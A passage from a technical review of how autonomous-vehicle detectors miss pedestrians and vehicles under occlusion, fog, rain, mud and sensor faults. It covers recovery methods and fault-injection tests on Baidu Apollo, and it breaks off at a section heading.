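On the faster drive, the detectors found the sign about 7 m too late. Braking alone takes 8.6 m at that speed, so the car would have had 0.4 s to react. Until then, none of the five detectors had found the sign. Agreement between detectors therefore doesn't show that a sign is absent when the same person could be blocking the view for all of them.

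The slower drive shows a different problem, because the detectors found a sign and then lost it. Software that cancels braking when an object disappears from the list of detections could have released the brakes 10 m from the sign. A tracker might have kept the sign on the list while the detectors missed it, but the test didn't include one.

Two drives are too few to show that the higher speed caused the late detection. The person may have blocked a different part of the approach each time, and on the slower drive the human driver braked to about 5 mph. Vassilev and colleagues don't report a drive without the person, so we can't tell how early the detectors would have found the sign in plain view. The threshold is also strict. If one of the five detectors misses the sign completely, the other four must average 0.94 confidence to reach it.

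The same detectors behaved similarly in the driving simulator CARLA. When a parked ambulance partly covered the sign in clear weather, average confidence passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 m. With the ambulance at night in rain, average confidence rose to 0.68, dropped to 0.55 and then recovered. Because the obstacles and speeds differed from those in the real drives, these results show that the simulator can produce the same kinds of failure but don't show that it predicts when they happen.

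### Real and machine-made fog

Outdoor fog tests show a type of loss that simple deletion does not reproduce. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) used a fog machine to put patches of fog between a LiDAR and vehicles parked 10–20 m away. They recorded the full light signal for each ray, before the sensor reduces it to a few points. This let them check whether the echo from the solid surface was still there and how it ranked against other echoes.

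In the densest fog, where the vehicles' echoes kept less than 40% of their normal strength on average, the vehicle's surface gave the strongest echo on only 11.6% of rays and one of the three strongest on 34.9%. A LiDAR that reports one point per ray would have lost nearly nine tenths of the surface. In moderate fog, where 40–70% of the strength remained, the surface gave the strongest echo on 26.4% of rays. Many of the missed echoes were still in the recorded signal, but other echoes were stronger. Ikeda and colleagues haven't yet published detector results, so it isn't clear how many vehicles a detector would miss.

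Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, drove a car with two roof LiDARs through heavy fog on a closed track in Korea and estimated the fog's density from the LiDAR echoes it produced. The density was 0.21–0.22 per metre in both reference recordings, over three times the density of the thickest fog in the earlier table. Lee converts this into a usable range of 17–19 m, but the formula is for how far people can see. The paper states a contrast of 5%, but the formula's constant corresponds to 2%; using 5% would give about 14 m. For a LiDAR with a 100 m range in clear air, the power formula used earlier gives about 10 m for a bright surface and 7 m for a dark coat. Both are less than the 13 m a car needs to detect an agent and stop from 30 km/h.

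Lee also tested predictions of the distance at which the LiDAR first detected an object. Over six fog runs, the predictions were off by an average of 1.99 m. They came from a regression fitted to other runs on the same track, so they may not be as accurate on other roads.

### Two years of British weather

Fog machines and rain chambers are convenient but don't always produce realistic weather. In one set of chamber recordings, sprinkler water appeared in the LiDAR data as vertical pillars. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (2026), Smith, Dudley and colleagues avoided this by leaving sensors outdoors from January 2022 to March 2024, aimed at fixed targets up to 250 m away. They also measured the weather at several points on the site.

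Their published examples include a morning when rain peaked at 112 mm per hour. The radar echo from a target 175 m away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its power. The LiDAR echoes from highly reflective panels also weakened, but the number of points on the panels increased. The same happened in fog with visibility as low as 49 m. Smith and colleagues suggest that water on the panels scattered more light back to the sensor.

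The panels were bright and less than 50 m away, so their echoes could lose much of their power and still register. The result doesn't mean that rain makes pedestrians easier to find. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* cites Kim and colleagues' finding that, on real roads, both the number of points and their intensity fell substantially as rain increased and visibility dropped. Still, a simulator that always removes points in rain will be wrong for some surfaces.

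Water on the equipment often mattered as much as water in the air. During a second spell of rain that day, at less than 7 mm per hour, droplets on the camera's window at times blurred the image more than the heavier rain had. The analysis probably understates this effect because it left out images in which droplets covered the target. All three kinds of sensor also took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped. In a separate fog event, the radar signal kept weakening through the morning while visibility stayed about the same, apparently because moisture was building up on the sensor and targets. A test that leaves radar data unchanged in fog does not account for this weakening.

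It is hard to set a safe limit based on rainfall. Even with five instruments measuring raindrops across the site, the rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 mm per hour in the heaviest rain. A car would normally have to rely on much coarser weather data.

Yang and Bos give another reason to be careful with point counts in snow. Across ten levels of snowfall in their Michigan data, the average number of points per car rose with snowfall (a correlation of 0.82), while distance showed no clear trend. They note that some of the extra points may be snowflakes that the LiDAR couldn't separate from the car. They also compared different cars at each level. Scanning the same parked car before and after a snowfall would separate these effects better.

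### Mud on the sensor

Dirt can remove almost all of a LiDAR's points. Park and colleagues drove a test vehicle through muddy off-road terrain in Nevada, and after one day the front LiDAR's visibility was close to zero. They then put mud on a LiDAR cover until it matched that visibility and aimed the sensor at a 1.5 m square panel that reflected 50% of the light. The number of points fell by up to 99.9%, and their intensity fell by up to 95.1%.

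This is more severe than the 90% loss at which BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version kept about half its score. The test was deliberately extreme, with the sensor fully covered and not cleaned. A car should be able to recognise such a complete loss and stop. A partly dirty sensor may be more dangerous, because it still returns plenty of points while missing a patch of its view.

### Which synthetic tests come closest

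Researchers chose random deletion partly because it is generic. *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (2023), for example, uses it to represent pulses lost to snow, rain and other causes of weak reflection. But according to *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, real weather affects LiDAR in three main ways: it adds false points, shortens range and lowers intensity. Random deletion adds no false points, removes the same share of points at every distance, and leaves the intensity of the remaining points unchanged.

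| Physical loss | Main error of random deletion | Closest synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle | Spreads the loss evenly over the agent and over time | Shadow mask |
| Patchy fog | Adds no false points and ignores where the fog is | Simulation of each ray through uneven fog |
| Rain | Removes points even from bright surfaces and leaves no water on the sensor | Simulated rain plus droplets on the sensor cover |
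| Settled snow on cars | Removes points where real snow may add them | None of the airborne-snow models |
| Mud on the cover | Leaves no fixed blind patch | Mask that stays fixed relative to the sensor |

The difference is clearest for the parked vehicle. If a car normally returns 3,000 points, randomly deleting 80% leaves about 600 in every frame, give or take 45. Behind the real obstacle, the count sometimes fell below ten and then rose to hundreds at the edge of the shadow. A detector could do well with 600 points in every frame and still miss the real car for several frames in a row.

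Hahner and colleagues' fog model is much better than random deletion because it weakens echoes with distance and adds false ones. *ResLPR* (2025) uses similar physics to change the position and intensity of points. But the Hahner model gives every ray the same fog. Ikeda and colleagues instead simulate a drifting plume released in front of the vehicles and trace the light through it, including light that scatters more than once. Their simulator probably comes closest to the fog in their outdoor tests, though they haven't yet shown that a detector trained or tested on the simulated data behaves the same way on the real data.

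None of these studies compares a detector's results on objects behind a real obstacle with its results on a synthetic copy of the same scene. The paired drives in *MR-LiDAR* would make this possible. A tester could apply a shadow mask to the drive without the obstacle and compare it with the real occluded drive frame by frame. Similar point counts would support the mask's geometry, and similar detections would support using masks to measure recall. The comparison should include the frames with fewer than 40 points.

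Even a close match would cover only one obstacle in one position. The other physical tests are also small, with two drives past a stop sign, eight arrangements of parked vehicles in fog, and a few mornings of weather in Britain. One late detection in two drives is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

These tests also hid cars, a sign and panels, but never a pedestrian. An obstacle that removes 80% of the points leaves 600 on the car in the example above, but only about eight on an adult at 13 m in nuScenes.

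## Recovery experiments: other sensors, memory, other viewpoints and a second look

Several methods can recover some of the agents that a detector misses because of a mask, a dead sensor or a parked truck. Some use evidence that the detector wasn't using, such as a child's outline in a camera image after the LiDAR fails. Others have no current data on the agent, so they can only make a guess, sometimes a good one, from earlier frames or the surroundings.

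A recovery rate means little without the number of false alarms at the same confidence threshold, because a detector can recover many hidden agents by guessing. Suppose a child stands behind one parked truck in twenty, and no sensor can see behind any of them. A detector that reports a child behind every truck recovers 100% of the hidden children but raises 19 false alarms for each one. Most of the studies below report only mAP or a similar average, which reflects false boxes but doesn't show how many a car would have to deal with.

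### Training with sensors missing

The simplest remedy for sensor dropout is to remove sensors at random during training. If the LiDAR data is sometimes missing, a fusion network makes large errors when it is, unless the network also learns to estimate positions from the images.

In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) trained a detector this way, with a dropout probability of 15%. The detector also estimates each sensor's reliability at each spot on the ground, using cues such as the density of LiDAR points, and weights the sensors accordingly. It scored 74.9% mAP on nuScenes with both sensors, about 63.8% without cameras (85.2% of the full score) and about 50.4% without LiDAR (67.3% of the full score).

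These retention rates don't show how much the training helped. Calculating a recovery fraction would require a version of the detector trained without dropout, and there isn't one. The result without LiDAR is still strong for a fusion detector. MEFormer, which did best without LiDAR in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, kept 58% of its score.

The detector scored 46.0% mAP in a simulation that narrows the LiDAR's field of view, which is lower than the 50.4% it scored with no LiDAR at all. Removing whole sensors in training may have taught the network to work without LiDAR, but not to recognise when LiDAR covers only part of the scene. The training also doesn't help when an obstacle blocks both sensors. In Narayanan and colleagues' example of a busy intersection, the detector missed several vehicles hidden behind others.

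Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) do provide a comparison in *SB-BEVFUSION*. They retrained the later layers of BEVFusion on each training example in three forms: with both sensors, with LiDAR only and with cameras only. When both sensors are present, the network averages their feature maps, and when one is missing, it uses the other sensor's map alone. The table shows mAP in per cent for ordinary BEVFusion, the retrained version and UniBEV, a detector designed for missing sensors.

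| Sensors available | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| LiDAR only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

With ordinary BEVFusion as the baseline, the recovery fractions are

$$\text{no cameras: } \frac{64.5-56.4}{66.9-56.4} = 77\% \qquad\qquad \text{no LiDAR: } \frac{20.0-1.1}{66.9-1.1} = 29\%$$

The retraining recovered most of the loss when the cameras failed, but that loss was small. Losing the LiDAR does far more damage, and without it the retrained network still scored much lower than the 35.6% that a separate camera-only BEVFusion gets from the same kind of images. One likely reason is that Essl and colleagues didn't retrain the layers that process the raw images, so those layers couldn't learn to estimate positions better. UniBEV did much better from cameras alone but scored about 3 points less with both sensors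 working.

Training with whole sensors missing also did little to help with a damaged LiDAR. In the test with the heaviest beam loss, ordinary BEVFusion had an NDS of 30.5% and the retrained version 31.9%. In the test with the mildest loss, the retrained version was about a point worse. A manufacturer that trains this way would have to test partial failures separately.

### Filling in a missing camera

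When one of six cameras fails and the car has no LiDAR, the neighbouring cameras still cover the edges of the missing view. *M^2-Occ* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses those edges to reconstruct the rest. Its network predicts an occupancy grid of half-metre cubes around the car. For a missing camera, it takes the overlapping strips from the feature maps on either side, puts a learned placeholder between them and fills in the middle. During training, it compares the result with the camera's actual features. A second module stores a typical feature pattern for each class, such as "car" or "pavement", and uses it to refine the predictions for uncertain cubes.

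The two measures of success count different things. Intersection over union (IoU) compares occupied cubes with empty ones, regardless of class. Mean IoU (mIoU) makes the same comparison for each of 16 classes and averages the results:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16}\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}$$

$TP$ is the number of cubes that the network correctly marks as occupied, $FP$ the number it wrongly marks as occupied, and $FN$ the number of occupied cubes it misses. Both measures penalise cubes wrongly marked as occupied, so a network that filled every gap would not score well. Large surfaces dominate the IoU, while the mIoU gives pedestrians the same weight as the road.

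With all six cameras, the unmodified network had an IoU of 31.18% and an mIoU of 17.23%. The table compares its scores with those of the new method when cameras are missing.

| Cameras missing | IoU, without and with remedy | IoU recovered | mIoU, without and with remedy | mIoU recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.70, 29.77 | 2.07 / 3.48 = 59% | 14.95, 16.25 | 1.30 / 2.28 = 57% |
| 3 | 20.00, 26.20 | 6.20 / 11.18 = 55% | 10.04, 11.69 | 1.65 / 7.19 = 23% |
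| 5 | 13.57, 20.24 | 6.67 / 17.61 = 38% | 4.49, 5.53 | 1.04 / 12.74 = 8% |

With five cameras missing, the network recovers over a third of the lost scene geometry but very little of the lost information about what the objects are. This is consistent with a good guess from context. Roads and buildings usually continue from one camera's view into the next, so the network can extend them correctly without seeing them. But a pedestrian in the middle of the missing view isn't visible at its edges. Without the front camera, this unseen middle is the wedge about 40° wide described earlier.

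The results by class support this explanation. When Lin and colleagues removed the rear camera, the remedy raised the overlap for road surface from 28.1% to 34.2% but lowered it for pedestrians from 8.7% to 6.0% and for traffic cones from 7.4% to 5.5%.

Adding the method to a different network, TPVFormer, also improved the scores for pedestrians, but mostly because the modified network was better at recognising pedestrians in general. Without the rear camera, the method raised pedestrian overlap from 17.1% to 26.7%, a gain of 9.6 points. With all six cameras working, it raised overlap from 19.6% to 28.9%, a gain of 9.3 points. A recovery fraction that leaves out the method's effect on clean data would count this general improvement as recovery from a camera failure.

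The reconstruction also takes time. On a workstation graphics card, processing one frame took 0.50 s with the ordinary network, 0.77 s with one camera missing and 1.25 s with five missing. At 30 km/h, a car travels a little over 2 m in the extra 0.27 s needed for one missing camera.

### Bridging short gaps and repairing damaged data

A loose connector or an overloaded processor can interrupt a sensor for a frame or two. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) adds a module to existing detectors to fill such gaps. The module stores features from the last six frames and uses them to predict a missing sensor's current features. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is and gives unreliable ones less influence when the two sensors' features are combined. The original detector stays unchanged, which makes the module easier to add to a finished system.

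They tested the module by dropping each camera or LiDAR input independently with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, so both inputs were missing at once in about 1%, 9% and 25% of frames. The table gives the share of lost mAP that the module recovered, calculated from their results.

| Detector | 10% dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 65% | 50% | 38% |
| BEVFusion | 33% | 29% | 9% |
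| CMT | 78% | 58% | 40% |
| MEFormer | 67% | 52% | 37% |

Recovery falls as gaps become longer and more frequent. If each frame is dropped independently with probability $p$, an interruption lasts $1/(1-p)$ frames on average, which is 1.1 frames at a 10% drop rate and 2 frames at 50%. The module therefore usually has recent data to use. These results are relevant to brief glitches but provide little evidence about a LiDAR that fails and stays off.

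The size of the recovery also depends on how badly the unmodified detector handles an empty input. Li and colleagues replaced missing data with zeros for every detector except UniBEV, which has its own way of handling an absent sensor. In that setup, CMT scored 0.26% mAP from cameras alone, compared with 37.8% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The two groups may have used differently trained weights and different substitutes for the missing data. Some of the recovery attributed to memory might come from training CMT to work without LiDAR.

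Damaged data need a different repair from missing data because some evidence remains. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) adds small correction modules just before a detector combines its sensor data. The modules use only the current frame, and their corrections start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only the modules to improve detection on artificially damaged data.

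The KITTI experiments used 20 kinds of simulated damage at five severities and a detector called Focals Conv-F. Its average precision for cars was 85.9% on clean data and 73.7% on damaged data. The repair raised the damaged score to 77.0%, recovering 27% of the loss, and left the clean score almost unchanged. It recovered more of the loss in simulated rain (46%), snow (39%) and fog (37%). In rain, the score rose from 42.0% to 62.2%.

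Thai and colleagues are unusual in showing recovered cars and false alarms together, though only for a few example scenes at one moderate severity, with a confidence threshold of 0.5:

| Simulated damage | Cars found before repair | Cars found after repair | Additional false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 |
| Rain | 5 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 0 |
| Fog | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
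| Moving objects distorted | 14 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 1 |

These scenes are illustrations, so the rates may not hold for the whole dataset. Still, the modules detected 24 more cars in the weather scenes without adding any false alarms, which suggests that they used real evidence. A further test on nuScenes, with the detector MoME, also suggests this. The repair raised mAP from 48.2% to 50.5% when the LiDAR had a limited field of view, but mAP went from 42.4% to 42.1% when there was no LiDAR data to use.

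### Remembering agents that have disappeared

If a child walks behind a truck, the car's sensors have already detected the child but provide no current data on them. The simple tracker described at the start keeps a well-established agent for only one second, while BeyondSight, the driving system by Papais and colleagues, keeps hidden agents for longer. BeyondSight extends SparseDrive, which detects agents from six cameras, predicts their movement and plans the car's path in one network.

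In each frame, BeyondSight moves every remembered agent to its expected position without using the new images. It then searches the images for agents, starting from those positions. Finally, it compares the results of the two steps, keeps the version of each agent with higher confidence, and estimates whether the agent is currently observable. BeyondSight can therefore keep an agent even when nothing in the images supports it.

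Training such a system requires labels for hidden agents, which ordinary nuScenes training discards. Papais and colleagues built a larger set called nuScenes-Permanence:

| Source of the labels | Boxes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with LiDAR or radar points | 932,000 | 70% |
| Existing boxes with no points | 266,000 | 20% |
| Positions interpolated between two sightings | 11,000 | 1% |
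| Positions extrapolated after the last sighting | 119,000 | 9% |

The number of boxes rose from 932,000 to 1.33 million, an increase of 43% (0.398 / 0.932). The reported increase of 30% is actually the added boxes' share of the new total. Two thirds of the added boxes were already in the annotations, but standard processing had filtered them out.

The extrapolated boxes are themselves predictions. A forecasting program, also adapted from SparseDrive, estimated most positions of moving agents that never reappeared. Papais and colleagues checked the reconstruction by hiding stretches of known paths and rebuilding them. The average error was 0.14 m for gaps of up to 2 s and 1.11 m for gaps of 4–6 s, and the error exceeded 3.2 m in a tenth of the longer gaps. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the labelling program could receive credit for a wrong position.

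The scoring needs changes too, since a correct box around a hidden agent normally counts as a false alarm. The new rule scores visible and hidden agents separately and ignores correct boxes that belong to the other group. For extrapolated positions, it also widens the distance within which a box counts as a hit:

$$d = d_0 + \alpha t + \beta v t + \gamma a t^2$$

Here $d_0$ is the usual nuScenes matching distance, $t$ is how long the agent has been hidden, and $v$ and $a$ are its last observed speed and acceleration. For pedestrians, $\alpha$ is 0.26, $\beta$ is 0.15 and $\gamma$ is 0.18. For a pedestrian who was walking at a steady 1.4 m/s and has been hidden for 2 s, the rule adds 0.94 m. The strictest distance grows from 0.5 to 1.4 m and the loosest from 4 to 4.9 m. This is fair to the detector because the hidden pedestrian's reference position is uncertain, but a detection may count as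 a hit even if it places a pedestrian who is in the road on the pavement.

On hidden agents, SparseDrive scored 0% mAP and BeyondSight 24.9%. SparseDrive may still have placed some boxes on hidden agents, because nuScenes discards the part of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. SparseDrive also hadn't been trained on such agents. After training on the new labels, it scored 2.1%, which is a fairer baseline. The system needs both memory and the new labels. Adding memory alone left the score at zero, while adding the first memory stage with the labels raised it to 12.6%.

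Recall for hidden agents looks better than mAP, but it comes with a large number of false alarms.

| Time since last seen | Recall | Share of boxes that are false | False boxes per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 62% | 85% | about 6 |
| 2–4 s | 53% | 89% | about 8 |
| 4–6 s | 35% | 98% | about 50 |

A planner that braked for every remembered agent would brake constantly. A higher confidence threshold would remove many of the false boxes and some of the correct ones, but there are no figures for that trade-off. The rapid increase after 4 s shows that memory becomes guesswork, since the agent may have stopped, turned or left. Papais and colleagues exclude sudden hidden manoeuvres from the benchmark because nobody could reconstruct them reliably from the recordings.

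A comparison with a plain tracker would also be useful. About half of the reconstructed labels belong to agents that weren't moving, and for those a tracker could leave the box where it was. The published comparisons cover only SparseDrive and partial versions of BeyondSight, so they don't show how much the learned memory improves on a plain tracker.

The memory did bring the planned paths somewhat closer to those of the human drivers, reducing the average distance from 0.61 to 0.54 m. On 600 samples in which a hidden agent came near the car's planned path, the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08. If these rates are percentages, like the others in the study, they amount to a drop from about 1 colliding plan to 0.5, averaged over several time horizons, which is too few to establish a reduction.

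Memory can help only with agents that the car has already seen. If a child was behind a truck before the car turned into the street, and has stayed hidden since, the car has no record of the child.

### Looking from another place

Another viewpoint can supply real evidence of that child. A car coming the other way, a sensor on a lamp post or the parked truck itself may have a clear line of sight. In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share sensor data or lists of detected agents by radio. One way to measure the benefit is an occlusion recovery rate:

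$$\text{occlusion recovery rate} = \frac{\text{hidden agents that another viewpoint detects}}{\text{all agents hidden from the car}}$$

In the earlier example, a mask hid 150 of 1,000 agents and the detector found 560 of the rest. If a roadside sensor detects 90 of the hidden agents, the occlusion recovery rate is 60%, and recall over all agents rises from 56% to 65%. The denominator has to come from a complete list of agents, including those that neither viewpoint can see. If the tester compiles the list from the roadside sensor's detections, the recovery rate is 100% by definition.

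The benefit depends on how many vehicles take part. Suppose $k$ passing vehicles could each see the child, and each shares data with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports the child is at most

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If three vehicles are in the right place, the chance that at least one shares its data is 88% when half of all vehicles share data, 49% when a fifth do and 14% when one in twenty does. With only one vehicle in the right place, the chance is 5% when one in twenty shares data. A dataset in which every equipped vehicle shares its data would therefore greatly overstate the benefit to an early customer. A roadside sensor avoids this problem, but only where a city has installed one.

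Shared detections also arrive late and slightly misplaced. If the sending vehicle's heading estimate is off by 1°, the reported position of a child 30 m away from it shifts sideways by 0.5 m. If the message is 0.3 s old and the child is running at 3 m/s, the position is out of date by another 0.9 m. The receiving car may then place the child on the wrong side of the kerb, or list the same child twice once its own sensors detect them. It also receives the sender's false alarms.

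A high occlusion recovery rate doesn't by itself mean fewer collisions. Many hidden agents are parked cars or people walking away from the road, and finding them doesn't prevent a collision. Sharing prevents a collision only if the hidden agent is about to enter the car's path, the message arrives before the car's own detection, and the extra time is enough to brake. At 30 km/h, a warning one second earlier gives the car another 8 m, which is more than the 5 m it needs for a hard stop. A test of collision risk should therefore replay the same encounters with and without sharing, count collisions and unnecessary braking, and repeat this at several levels of participation.

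### A second look where it matters

Some agents are in plain view but too small for the detector to find at the resolution it uses. Running the detector on full-resolution images takes a lot of computing power, so a car might first process a reduced image and then process selected parts again at full resolution. Choosing those parts is difficult because the detector gives no location for an agent it missed.

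Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner to decide. Their detector first processes the front camera's image at a width of 320 pixels. The method then adds an imaginary object to the resulting list, at one position after another, and checks whether the planner would choose a different action. If $S$ is the list of detected agents, $\pi(S)$ the planner's action and $o_x$ an imaginary object at position $x$, the places that deserve a second look are

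$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \ne \pi(S)\}$$

The planner in the main tests slows down if stopping short of an object in its path requires a deceleration of at least 1.0 m/s², brakes hard if it requires at least 3.5 m/s², and otherwise keeps its speed. At 30 km/h, ignoring reaction time, stopping for a stationary object requires 1.0 m/s² if the object is 35 m away and 3.5 m/s² if it is 10 m away. On an apparently empty road, the area to check therefore reaches about 35 m ahead. If the car is already slowing down for something, only an object within about 10 m would make it brake harder, so the area to check is smaller.

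The detector processes this area again at three times the resolution. This increases the height of a child 30 m away from about 8 pixels in the reduced nuScenes image to about 25. The method also rechecks the detections that made the planner brake, because they may be false or misplaced. If the new results change the action, it repeats the process, up to three rounds in total.

Pham and colleagues prove that, for some types of planner, the method leads to the same action as processing the whole image at the higher resolution. They assume that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, and that the crops cover every object that could change the action. Real images meet these conditions only approximately, but the actions matched in 97.5–98.7% of frames. The proof guarantees only that the method matches the higher-resolution detector, so if that detector also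 misses the child, the car drives on in both cases.

### Deleted detections and natural misses

The same experiments show that testing on deleted detections instead of real misses can inflate the recovery figure. Pham and colleagues looked at objects that by themselves required the car to brake. The second look found 93–97% of these objects when the researchers had deleted them from the first detection list, but 41%, 51% and 75% on the three datasets when the first pass had missed them on its own.

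Deletion gives higher recovery figures because it selects easy objects. An object can be deleted from the list only if the detector has already found it, so it is probably large, clear and well lit. A natural miss usually has a cause, such as distance, darkness or an obstacle, which may still be there at the second look.

A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all agents are easy, with a 95% chance of detection at each look, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Apart from this difference, the two looks are independent. The chance that the second look finds an agent is then

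$$\text{after a deleted detection: } \frac{0.5(0.95)^2+0.5(0.10)^2}{0.5(0.95)+0.5(0.10)} = 87\%$$

$$\text{after a natural miss: } \frac{0.5(0.05)(0.95)+0.5(0.90)(0.10)}{0.5(0.05)+0.5(0.90)} = 14\%$$

The detector is the same in both cases, and only the mix of easy and hard agents differs. Deleting detections is still a useful way to check that a method looks in the right places. In that test, two methods that don't probe the planner found only 21–26% of the objects. But a safety argument should use the recovery rate for natural misses.

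The second look found 24–45% of the pedestrians and cyclists that the first pass had missed. Processing the whole image at a width of 512 pixels found 0–21% of them and took more computing. The higher-resolution detector limits how many missed objects can be recovered. Over all classes, the second look found 85–97% of the missed objects that this detector could find, so finding most of the rest would require a better detector, a better camera or a different viewpoint.

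Pham and colleagues also report false braking, which makes their results easier to interpret than a recovery rate alone. The table gives averages over the three datasets. An episode is an unbroken period in which the car had to brake. It counts as found if the car braked at any point during that period.

| Method | Required episodes in which the car braked | Braking that was necessary |
|---|---|---|
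| First pass only | 72.6% | 23.9% |
| First pass with better distance and speed estimates | 61.6% | 47.1% |
| Second look with the same estimates | 64.8% | 64.0% |
| Whole image at the higher resolution, same estimates | 67.9% | 55.1% |

The first pass alone responded to the most episodes, but about three quarters of its braking was unnecessary. With the better estimates of distance and speed, adding the second look raised the share of episodes found by 3 points and the share of braking that was necessary by 17 points. The second look mainly helped by preventing unnecessary braking, which the 41–75% recovery of missed objects doesn't measure. This table also counts late braking as a success, so it can't show whether the car would have stopped in time.

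The planner reacts only to objects within 1.2 m of the centre of the car's path, so even if the second look found a child standing 2 m to the right, the car would keep its speed unless the child moved into that strip. A higher resolution also reveals nothing behind a parked truck, but the same probing could still identify hidden space where an agent would make the car brake. If no sensor can check that space, the planner can slow the car before reaching it.

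## Whole-vehicle tests: when a missed agent becomes a collision

Detecting an agent prevents a collision only if the car still has room to stop or steer away. Whole-vehicle tests run the detector, planner and brakes together, in a simulator or on a road, and record whether the car hits anything.

### From missed frames to impact speed

If a detector running at $f$ frames per second misses an agent for $n$ frames, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

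$$d = v\left(t_r + \frac{n}{f}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, where $t_r$ is the reaction time after detection and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, five missed frames cost 6.9 m before braking starts. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and a hard stop at 7 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 17.9 to 24.9 m.

Now put a child exactly 17.9 m ahead, where a car that missed no frames would just stop in time. A car that misses $n$ frames hits the child at

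$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,a\,v\,n}{f}}$$

or at its full speed, if that is lower.

| Missed frames | Distance lost | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 km/h |
| 1 | 1.4 m | 16 km/h |
| 2 | 2.8 m | 22 km/h |
| 5 | 6.9 m | 35 km/h |
| 10 | 13.9 m | 50 km/h |

mAP barely registers a delay like this, as Mao and colleagues showed by deleting each object's first detections. For the child 17.9 m ahead, five missed frames turn a safe stop into an impact at 35 km/h, which can be fatal.

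A large fall in mAP can also be harmless. At 20 km/h the same car needs about 4 m to stop. A detector that lost every agent more than 30 m away would score far worse, but the car could still stop for anyone standing in its path.

### Why a run of misses is worse

A detector that misses a stopped car in 20 of 100 frames has a recall of 80%. If it misses every fifth frame, the simple tracker described at the start never loses the car. If the 20 misses come in a row, the tracker drops the car after ten, and the planner receives no sign of it for the other ten. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 13.9 m during those ten frames, slightly more than its braking distance. Recall is the same in both cases. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) points out that detection metrics don't measure how boxes relate over time.

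Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, therefore define danger by patterns of errors. A hazardous pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies their method to a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, these 14 misses last 1.4 s.

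If a detector missed one frame in five at random, the chance of 14 misses in a row starting at any given frame would be about one in six billion. Real misses tend to persist from frame to frame, so the true chance can be far higher.

Shorter gaps can also cause crashes. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports tests in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 s. Emergency braking started 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. A frame-by-frame score would show the detector as recovered by then.

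### Sensor faults in Baidu Apollo

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* presents FADE, a tool that can inject 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults into Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system that combines both sensors. Some faults are damage to the sensor, such as a cracked lens or a LiDAR knocked out of position, and others come from outside, such as mud or glare.

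The tool runs each simulated scenario twice, with and without the fault, and counts a violation only if the fault-free car completes the drive safely. It then uses a genetic algorithm to search for worse versions of the fault. The algorithm keeps the settings that bring the car closest to a collision or push it furthest from its normal path, then combines and alters them to produce new settings to test. The table shows the average number of violations, apparently out of 100 scenarios for each fault.

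| Camera fault | Violations | LiDAR fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Internal circuit noise | 51.0 |
| Camera tilted | 0.6 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Dust on the lens | 1.8 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Rain, snow or mud on the cover | 85.8 |
| Lens partly covered | 25.8 | LiDAR displaced | 90.6 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | LiDAR tilted | 95.0 |

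LiDAR faults did far more harm than camera faults, as in the detection benchmarks. The two worst, tilting and displacement, caused more violations than losing beams. They put agents in the wrong place without deleting any points, so tests that only remove data would miss them.

The search looks for harmful settings, while a fleet would also meet milder ones, so these numbers aren't failure rates. They count violations, which include collisions but also blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. A car that noticed its LiDAR had failed and pulled over could therefore count as unsafe, although stopping may be the best response. The published totals don't separate violations by type.

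The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a small real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes as road users. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or tilted the LiDAR, and shone a bright torch at the sensors. The violations recurred in 60% of cases with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, 80% with a displaced LiDAR, 82% with a tilted one and 92% with strong light.

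Most of the simulated failures were therefore real weaknesses. But the researchers chose only cases that had failed in simulation, so the experiment can't measure how often the real car would fail where the simulated one had passed. For a safety claim, failures that the simulation misses matter more than failures it wrongly predicts.

### Sensor faults on a public street

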